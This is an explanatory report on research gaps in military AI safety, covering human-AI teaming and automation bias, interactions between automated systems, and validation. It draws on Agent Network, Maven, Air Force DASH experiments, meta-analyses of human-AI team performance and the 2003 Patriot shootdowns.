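# Research gaps in military AI safety: human-machine teaming, machine-to-machine interaction and validation

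## What are the three research gaps, and who identified them?

Military AI safety is the study of how AI systems used by armed forces can fail, and how to prevent those failures or limit the harm they do. Researchers and official commissions, most of them American, have identified three subjects about which too little is known: how people and AI systems work together, how automated systems affect one another, and what evidence would show that a system will behave acceptably outside its test conditions. All three appear in a programme that the US Defense Department announced in June 2026.

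### Agent Network

The department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, unveiled Agent Network on June 25, 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The two companies taking part are Palantir, whose software underlies the department's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a firm led by military and intelligence veterans that supplies technology for coordinating agents.

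Maven, for example, uses image-recognition models to draw a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone video, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The operator can then select the target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, told a House committee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury. That number covers strikes the two systems supported in some way, so it doesn't mean that software picked 13,000 targets.

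The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Whether that holds in practice depends on what commanders do with the options on the screen. This is a matter of human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task and each depends on what the other does. The Atlantic Council (2023) urged the department to count work with software that has no physical form, such as decision support, as human-machine teaming. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means the officer follows the machine when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A well-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. An officer can check one option against other sources in an hour but probably cannot check dozens, and may then approve them without exercising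 real judgment.

The agents will also affect one another. Machine-to-machine interaction means automated systems responding to one another's outputs or actions, whether on the same side or on opposing sides. If one agent misreads a radar report and a second bases an option on the misreading, the error may look to the commander like a finding that two agents share. An opposing state's automated systems might react to the movements that follow, and Agent Network would scan those reactions as new intelligence. Engineers call behaviour emergent when a group of components produces it but none of them shows it when tested alone. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) open *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* with the example of Agent Network. They warn that emergent behaviour is hard to trace to any one component, and that delegation from agent to agent leaves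 less time between a failure and its consequences.

Another gap is in validation, which checks that a system does what its users need in real conditions. Verification checks only that the system meets its specification. Developers can verify with a stopwatch that options arrive within seconds. It is far harder to validate that the options are good in a crisis unlike any the developers had data for, because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Verification and validation are both part of test and evaluation, which means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. The department promises rigorous testing of Agent Network throughout development and fielding, but its release gives no criteria or results.

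An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. Richard and colleagues worry most about the link. A programme can have a clear claim and many test results, and still lack a good reason to think that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in the field. In most office software that would be a nuisance, but targeting is a high-consequence domain, where one failure can kill many people, start or widen a conflict, or do other irreversible damage. Jose (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, argues that the lack of test procedures for such uses is itself a significant source of risk.

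### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in practice

Writers on the subject describe both gaps in knowledge, where nobody has the answer, and gaps in practice, where somebody has the answer but the people who write requirements, buy systems or train crews do not apply it.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a gap in practice. Psychologists and engineers have learned a good deal about how people use automation, but buyers of operational military systems do not systematically apply it. In response, MITRE turned the literature into general interface requirements. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description, identifies a gap in knowledge, calling the safety assessment of autonomous systems "an open basic research problem". Engineers may know which properties they want the whole system to keep, but no current method translates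 those properties into software requirements that a tester could verify, least of all where people and machines act as a team.

Better contracts, training, staffing and test ranges can close a gap in practice, but a gap in knowledge calls for basic research, which seeks general understanding rather than a product. The US defence budget gives basic research its own category, 6.1. The results are often a public good, which others can use without paying, so whoever funds the research captures only part of its value. A gap in knowledge can therefore stay open even where everyone would gain from closing it.

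Many problems are partly gaps in practice and partly gaps in method. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) stated that the human-machine teams the Department of Defense was then developing had never undergone test and evaluation. Four years later the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, listed calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the things to test. That is progress in practice, but an instruction to test for emergent behaviour does not supply a method for finding it. Without a method, a programme office may formally comply and learn little.

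### The 2019 workshop

The department's Basic Research Office produced an early overview of the teaming problem. On July 16 and 17, 2019, it brought 21 researchers in AI, robotics, psychology and neuroscience to Arlington, Virginia. Seventeen came from universities, three from military laboratories and one from IBM. Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, who chaired the meeting, reported its conclusions in *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop* (2019).

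The participants started from the view that intelligent machines were still tools, not teammates. A tool needs its user's full attention, while a teammate anticipates what the other will do, says when it cannot finish a task, and notices when someone needs help. To do this, each member of the team, human or machine, needs models of itself, its teammate and the team's goals to guide what it perceives, communicates and does. The participants tried the idea out on three settings, none of which involved choosing targets: software assistants for intelligence, cyber security and learning; naval maintenance; and search and rescue after a disaster. The imagined intelligence assistant would understand context, ask questions to fill gaps in its knowledge and offer information when the user needed it, which is fairly close to what the department now wants from Agent Network.

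The participants sorted the research into four areas and gave each a timetable.

| Area | Open question in 2019 | Work for the next 5–10 years | Work for 10–20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capabilities | How people think, learn and juggle goals in complex, changing situations | Experiments on language and long tasks in realistic settings; less invasive sensors of brain activity | Models of how several mental processes work together over long periods |
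| Human models of machines | How much a person must know about a machine to work with it, and how a machine earns and keeps trust | Experiments with different mixes of people and machines; machines that explain themselves in simple tasks | Theories of how explanation and predictability together affect trust |
| Machine capabilities | Which abilities a machine teammate needs for which task | Extended dialogue about a task; learning from human instruction | Machines that predict their surroundings and understand speech in context |
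| Machine models of humans | Which human traits a machine must represent, and how finely | Experiments on specific tasks; personal models that update as the work goes on | Models of a teammate that carry over from one task to another |

In all four areas, most of what psychologists knew came from short, controlled laboratory tasks, and they could not say whether it would hold in the long, confused situations where a machine teammate would be most useful. For instance, mathematical models of how people plan were precise enough to build into a machine, but researchers had tested them mainly on small problems.

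Laird and colleagues admitted they were unsure what people believe about machines. People readily attribute intentions even to moving shapes on a screen, so they easily overestimate a machine, and the resulting disappointment can wreck the team. A machine teammate can also add to a person's workload if the person has to keep checking it. The participants did not settle whether machines should reason as people do. If machines did, people could predict them with the skills they already use on one another, but a simpler model may be easier to follow for many tasks. The participants also could not say when more information about a machine's inner workings helps trust and when it does harm. They noted that users had often abandoned costly tools they did not trust.

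Progress in each of the four areas helps the others. Better knowledge of people allows better machine models of people, which improve teaming experiments, which in turn show how people understand machines. A lack of progress in one area can hold up the rest, and the participants thought the academic disciplines were badly placed to prevent that because they have separate vocabularies, measures of success and conferences. They proposed seed money for collaborations across fields and large grants for teams of investigators. Some also wanted a shared public store of general knowledge for machines to use, and open datasets that capture the complexity of real situations, which existing datasets did not. Because research built on broad assumptions can miss what a given job requires, the last proposals were detailed studies of particular uses, with prize competitions around them.

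The participants expected that from 2024 to 2029 machines would have simple language and planning skills, under controlled conditions. Large language models have exceeded that forecast. Progress has been much slower on the questions of trust and of what a person needs to know about a machine.

### How the agenda grew

The workshop covered only human-machine teaming. Later that year, Imbrie and Kania identified all three problems in a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They described new risks where people and machines interact, the difficulty of testing AI systems, and the possibility that interactions between AI systems could be unpredictable and so raise the danger of unintended escalation.

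In October 2020, two former senior officials, Michèle Flournoy and Avril Haines, and Gabrielle Chefitz published a report on testing, *Building Trust Through Testing*, through the consultancy WestExec Advisors. According to CSET's summary, they argued that a robust test system would raise trust in military AI and so speed its deployment. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 final report, covered both teaming and testing. It found that people both over-trust and under-trust machines, and that the government would need an entirely new type of testing.

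The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divided the teaming problem into 57 research objectives. Their *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) focused on the Air Force, which, Federal News Network reported, could not yet test AI nearly as rigorously as it requires for other weapons. Their *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) set out research to combine machine learning with safety engineering.

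These documents agree, but their findings are not independent. The 2022 report, for example, quotes the Commission on the need for research into teaming and reliability. All the documents are also American, so their order of priorities reflects an American view. None of the five main documents, from the 2019 workshop to the 2023 report, focuses on machine-to-machine interaction. It appears in passing, usually as one more thing a good test should cover.

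### What sets defence apart

Companies also have users who trust software too much, and they deploy systems that behave unexpectedly. At a CSET panel in 2020, Chefitz advised the department to study the best private practice, including lessons from self-driving car accidents. But there are limits to what the department can borrow, because defence systems are more complex, more consequential and more regulated than commercial ones, according to the 2023 National Academies committee.

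One reason is that an enemy will try to poison the data or make the system malfunction. As Flournoy put it at the same panel, "the adversary gets a vote". Banks and email providers also face attacks from fraudsters and spammers, but a hostile state has its own laboratories and can save an attack until it matters most. Test scores are therefore a less reliable guide to performance in combat. If a system recognises 98 of 100 vehicles on a range, an opponent will study the two it missed and try to make every vehicle look like them. Enemies may also target the operator, and in 2022 the National Academies asked for research on attacks that exploit the biases people and AI systems develop together.

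Data on real combat are scarce. A maker of driving software can collect road data every day, whereas wars are infrequent and differ in terrain, weapons and opponents. A campaign on the scale of Epic Fury generates many records, but they describe only that campaign, and the next opponent may fight differently. Distribution shift is therefore close to normal for military systems. Exercises supply only some of the missing data, and Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told the CSET panel that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range.

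The failures that matter most are rare and severe. An average score is good enough for judging a shop's recommendation software, which loses a few sales if it errs once in a hundred times, but it is little help in judging a warning system whose single worst error could start a war. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research body that advises the Pentagon, adds that moving mental work from people to machines enlarges the "failure surface" in ways not yet well understood. Mistakes that training and common sense used to prevent now need explicit checks. Civil aviation and nuclear power also face rare disasters, and Richard and colleagues look to both for methods of assurance.

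Those industries, however, can learn from accidents more publicly than armed forces can. Militaries keep secret what their systems can do, the data behind them and often their failures, so outside scientists have little to check or build on. US defence programmes also have one organisation build the system and a separate government body test it. Many new methods for testing machine learning come from researchers who work directly on the models, and Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) found many of the new methods inadequate there because of that separation.

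## How well do people and AI systems work together?

Armed forces keep people in charge of AI systems partly because they expect people to catch the machines' mistakes. In experiments, people working with an AI system do better on average than people working alone, but the combination does worse than the stronger of the two would alone. An officer can therefore make a very good system's decisions worse, but may also be the only check on its worst errors.

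### When does a person improve on the machine?

Suppose an AI system sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile, and an officer sees each answer before making the final decision. The accuracy of the pair is

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

where p is the AI's own accuracy, a is the chance that the officer ends up right when the AI is right, and r is the chance that the officer ends up right when the AI is wrong. An officer who accepts everything on the screen has a = 1 and r = 0, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. With perfectly calibrated reliance, a and r would both equal 1 and the pair would never err. Automation bias lowers r. The opposite fault, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it, and it lowers a.

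If a system has p = 0.90 and an officer has a = 0.95, then in 1,000 contacts the AI gets 900 right and the officer wrongly overrules it on 45 of those. The AI gets the other 100 wrong, so the pair beats the AI alone only if the officer corrects more than 45 of them, which requires an r above 0.45. If r is only 0.30, the officer corrects 30 and the pair gets 855 + 30 = 885 contacts right, an accuracy of 0.885. The officer rarely overrules good advice and catches almost a third of the errors, but the results are still slightly worse than the AI's alone.

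In general, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the officer corrects more errors than they introduce, which requires (1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a). As the AI improves, the officer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a correct answer. The table keeps a at 0.95 and changes only the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy (p) | AI errors in 1,000 contacts | Correct answers the officer spoils | Share of AI errors the officer must repair to break even |
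|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 300 | 35 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 50 | about 48 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 10 | about 50 | impossible |

With the 99% system, an officer who caught all ten errors would still lower the score by wrongly changing more than ten correct answers. To raise the score, the officer would have to leave about 99% of the correct answers alone.

People also behave differently as the machine gets more accurate. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and the officer sees fewer of them to learn from. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier studies, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So r tends to fall as the machine improves, although the arithmetic requires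 it to rise.

The formula counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for targeting. If letting an AI error through does ten times as much harm as wrongly overruling a correct answer, the officer supervising the 99% system breaks even by catching five of its ten errors. This is probably the best performance argument for keeping a person supervising a very accurate machine, but it depends on knowing r, which is hard to measure. At the natural error rate, testers would need 1,000 contacts to see ten errors. They can plant extra errors, but operators who meet errors often will probably watch more closely than they would in service.

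### What the general experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people, an AI system and the two combined did on the same task. To compare studies with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, a small loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

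People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same in both. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews when working alone and 69% when working with the AI. They scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds alone and 90% with the AI. The formula implies that participants' final answers were right for at least 63% of the birds the AI misclassified. In the review task, their final answers were wrong for more than 5% of the reviews the AI had classified correctly, however many of its errors they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

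The type of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse with AI than the better of the person or the AI would have done alone (g = −0.27). Those who created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. Choosing among strike options is the first kind of task, so the negative result is more relevant here. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add hoping to improve how people rely on AI, made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision, as the US Defense Department also describes for Agent Network. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance.

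Most of these experiments predate current systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore ran a new analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, which came to 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by g = 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included the AI's score on its own, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

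The new numbers have limitations. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and the few experiments that tested the AI alone may be unusual in other ways. Peer review is also slow, so many of the models in those papers are probably well behind the ones now in use. But the old and new analyses share almost no studies and found the same direction for both effects, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one generation of AI.

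Two findings changed. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone, and dividing the work was associated with better results against both yardsticks. In 2024, the evidence on dividing the work consisted of four comparisons and showed no significant effect. Both new findings are correlations across very different studies, so they don't prove that a military system would improve if its designers adopted either practice. Division of labour still looks more promising, because it avoids asking a person to second-guess a machine on the part of the task where the machine is stronger.

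### Experiments on military tasks

The participants in the 2024 analysis included doctors, students and online workers, but there is much less evidence on soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, an adviser made a recommendation and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

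Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as participants' knowledge of AI increased. The chance of switching after the AI's advice was 20% among participants with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with some, and dropped to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more.

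The survey dates from 2022, before current systems. Its age matters less than usual because the "AI" was only a label on a scripted recommendation, although newer models may have changed what people expect of that label. A bigger problem is that the curve counts switches towards both good and bad advice, so it measures reliance more than bias. The advice was also deliberately right only about half the time. A fielded system should be right far more often, and its users would struggle to stay alert for rare errors, a difficulty that a ten-round session cannot reproduce.

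In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, apparently out of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

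Cadets also switched more often when the adviser came with a claim of extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when it did not (4.6%). The claim made little difference to the civilians.

The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues counted them as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for civilians. These figures probably overstate aversion to the machine's advice. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so many of the counted rejections may come from cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

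The result is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but its cause is unclear. The cadets' AI education may explain it, but so may West Point's selection of cadets or the three years between the civilians' test and theirs. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two options. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not adjust for every other difference. Cadets are not serving officers, and a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is very different from a night shift at a radar screen. The design also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

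The US Air Force has tested current AI tools with military operators in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official military account, describes the third round, held in 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. AI systems wrote battle plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best system's plans, 97% were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

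These are the Air Force's numbers about its own programme, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance. They also omit the accuracy of officers and machines working together, which is how commanders would use the system. If the 97% figure held in the field, an officer who rejected more than about 3% of the good plans would make the results worse, even if they caught every bad one. But a viable plan can still be a poor choice, so an officer might help by picking the best of several.

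It is difficult for an officer to pick the best solution when AI systems produce so many. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reported that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour during a 2025 experiment, an average of more than 300 per problem. The systems also ranked their solutions. An officer has time to consider only the first few, so in practice the officer relies on the ranking.

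The Air Force saw faster decisions and better teaming in a later trial called MASH, according to Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*. Researchers also collected data on operators' workload in the latest DASH exercise, as Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported. Speed and workload are worth measuring, but commanders can't tell from them how often officers catch bad plans. To measure that, researchers would have to plant bad plans and count how many the officers catch. The Pentagon's planned tests of human-AI teams would be a good place to do this.

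### What supervision demands

In the survey experiments, a person responded to each recommendation. In much military automation, the machine instead acts by itself, and a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, or on-the-loop control. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that people are very poor at it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot air defence missile system for more than 35 years when he wrote it.

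To step in usefully, an operator needs situation awareness, which is an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People build this awareness by controlling a system by hand and tend to lose it when they only monitor. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who only monitor a system notice an abnormal situation later and take longer to act on it. Their basic skills can also fade, as has happened to pilots who rely too heavily on automated flight controls. Simulators only partly help, because the extreme situations that call for human skill are also the hardest to rehearse.

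Staying alert is hard work in itself. After the 2003 accidents, Michael Vane, the Army general in charge of air defence, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

An operator can intervene in time only if noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding and acting takes less time than is left before the damage is done. In ballistic missile defence there often isn't enough time, and training can't entirely fix that. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, where operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed. People control such a system mainly by choosing when to switch it on and under what limits, because a veto adds little control when nobody has time to use it.

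Automation doesn't always reduce workload. The operator has fewer things to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, because automated systems have more components. Workload also rises when one person oversees many machines. Suppose each drone needs one minute of attention in every ten, at unpredictable moments. Ten drones would fill the operator's time. With five, the other four take up 40% of that time, so when the fifth needs help, there is roughly a 40% chance that the operator is busy. This estimate is optimistic, because the operator also needs time to rebuild situation awareness after each switch, and several drones would need help at once in an attack.

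The National Academies concluded in 2022 that keeping people aware of fast on-the-loop operations would require breakthroughs in how systems present information and in what AI can do. Plans to have one operator supervise AI agents assume that those breakthroughs will come or are unnecessary.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries accidentally shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot's automation was far simpler than current AI, but its crews, like many operators of newer systems, were responsible for stopping the machine when it was wrong.

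Patriot can fire in semi-automatic mode, which requires an operator's permission, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The engagement rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off.

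That changed in 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in it. In an unpublished paper the following year, Hawley warned against relying on the mode, but the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews.

The Tornado was the first aircraft lost. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then apparently wanted an extra check before any further shot, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

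Next, radar interference created a false track that Patriot identified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and detected the F-18 instead.

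In the formula's terms, the machine was wrong in both cases and the people failed to correct it. The second case also shows that a safeguard can backfire. Putting the launchers on standby gave the commanders a second look, but it also meant that a routine order acted as a command to shoot.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes the inquiry that followed in 2004. A team from the Army Research Laboratory read the records, interviewed people and watched crews train and operate. General Vane worried about a lack of vigilance and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, who took part, found that the Army had trusted the system naively and had trained its crews in rote drills that gave them little practice in judging doubtful cases. US policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had defined the term clearly, and officials could claim to meet it by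 doing little more than seating someone at the console. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

The Army's board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, because the crews had followed their training and what their commanders had taught them. His explanation is more useful for prevention, because punishing one officer leaves the next with the same drills, screen and confusing order.

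The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and taught crews to question how the system classifies a track. By 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still reassigned operators under its personnel rules before they became expert. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

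Jeffrey Ding doesn't put training and culture first. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk in four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns, though he doesn't deny that human error played a part. The two accounts overlap more than they conflict, since Hawley also criticises an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to influence a decision, and a procurement process that fixed requirements too early. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, likewise describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. The disagreement matters mainly for what to fix first. Better training can begin with the system already in the field, but a flaw in the control logic may leave even a good crew too little opportunity to intervene.

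Greater scepticism towards the machine is not enough to prevent accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, its warship combat system, and finds that Army practice leaned towards trusting the system and Navy practice towards trusting the human. Yet in 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the 2026 West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If so, the Navy's accident came from rejecting a correct output, while the Army's came from accepting incorrect ones. However, *Vincennes* is also one of Ding's four cases, so researchers still disagree about how much the crew was to blame.

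### Has research met the needs identified in 2022?

The National Academies sorted their 57 objectives by date, with the most urgent due within one to five years, or by 2027. Progress on the four broad needs below has been uneven.

The National Academies committee wanted models that predict how a human-AI team will perform, and better ways to design and test such teams, especially near the limits of what the AI can do. It gave the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Since then, measurement has improved a little and prediction much less. Researchers now clearly distinguish between a team that outperforms the person alone and one that outperforms whichever of the person and the AI does better alone. The Pentagon, in its 2025 guidebook, also tells testers to look at calibrated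 trust.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the British engineering firm Synoptix propose a method for analysing risks in how people and machines interact. An analyst draws the person and the machine as two linked cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them. For each point, the analyst asks what would happen if the machine's output were inaccurate, changed too often or took too long to understand, and traces the effects through the rest of the system. For example, a controller who can't understand a recommendation in time might ignore the machine in future or accept its advice blindly.

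This is a sensible checklist, but Larwood and colleagues demonstrated it only on an invented air traffic control system. No one will know whether it predicts real failures until someone applies it to a real system and compares the predictions with what happens.

The committee asked how trust develops, how it recovers after a failure and how it changes when the team's goals change. These questions remain largely unanswered. The aircraft experiments lasted minutes, and a single session cannot reproduce the years of apparent success over which Patriot crews lost their wariness. Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2026 that their estimates do not establish long-term effects on learning or the retention of skills.

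Researchers partly understand how to show operators enough of a machine's reasoning to judge it while leaving them time to act. Much of the research the committee found was about helping developers understand a model, and far less was about helping users under time pressure. Since then, the evidence on explanations has moved from no significant effect in 2024 to a positive association in 2026. However, a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. In that review, the designs that worked best against automation bias pushed people to check the output for themselves. Nobody has yet turned these findings into a rule for how much information to show a targeting officer who has thirty seconds to decide.

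Training has the most encouraging evidence, but it has not been proven to work. The committee wanted people and AI systems to train as a unit on simulated events that include rare and novel failures. The West Point results are consistent with education improving reliance, and the DASH exercises put operators and software developers in the same room. To show that training works, researchers would have to assign comparable crews at random to different courses and then, months later, measure both a and r. Such a study would cost little compared with an air defence battery, so the main obstacle is probably access to crews and their time.

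### Is "team" the right word?

One could reasonably object to calling any of this teamwork. A human teammate cares about the outcome, can refuse an order and answers for mistakes, and software does none of these things. The term "teamwork" may encourage operators to trust a program as they would a colleague. It may also blur responsibility after an accident by implying that the machine shares the blame. On this view, an AI system is a tool, however complicated, and people should talk about using it well. Participants in the Pentagon's 2019 workshop also regarded the machines of the time as tools.

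The National Academies committee defends the word "team" on practical grounds. Designers who think of a person and an AI system as a team have to ask who takes over when the other is overloaded, how each learns that the goal has changed, and how they will practise together, as well as whether the system performs its function, which is what they would ask of a tool. The F-18 case supports this argument. The Patriot battery could do what its mode required, but the officer giving the order had lost track of which mode it was in. Keeping a shared picture of the situation is what the committee means by teamwork.

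People can also trust software too much when no one calls it a teammate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point to the British Post Office, where managers believed a faulty accounting system over their own staff and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted.

The objection is stronger on responsibility and the reply is stronger on design, but the two are compatible. An engineer can plan for shared awareness and backup without suggesting to the operator that the software is a colleague. Researchers could easily test whether the label itself changes behaviour by giving two groups of operators the same system, calling it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and comparing the groups' values of a and r. The aircraft experiments don't test this, because every adviser, human or AI, was introduced as a member of the participant's team.

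## What happens when machines respond to other machines?

Two automated systems that each behave sensibly alone can push each other into behaviour nobody intended, sometimes before a person notices. Engineers and market regulators understand how this happens, because it has already produced absurd prices and a stock market crash. It is much less clear whether such interactions could turn a military confrontation into a war. Most of the published evidence comes from wargames and simulations, and their results depend heavily on the rules used.

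### Three kinds of encounter

When machines belong to the same force, that force can test them together, read their messages and switch them off. Drone swarms are one example. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, including American software that coordinates swarms and a Chinese aircraft that carries them.

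Machines used by the same force are likely to share faults. Suppose two programs check radar tracks, and each wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false track in 400. If they are copies of one model, they may fail on nearly the same tracks, which would keep the joint error rate close to 5%. Agreement between them then raises confidence without adding much evidence that a track is real. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) makes a similar point about simulations. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs measure the model's answer precisely, but that answer may be skewed.

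Allies build their machines separately and keep some of the code and data secret from each other. An early failure between allied machines came in 2003, when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Air defence radars send a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so the battery received no reply and could not tell a friend with broken equipment from an enemy. AI systems would exchange more complicated messages, which leaves more room for misunderstanding. If an ally's system reports a target with 90% confidence, it may be right nine times in ten, or the figure may be uncalibrated and much less informative.

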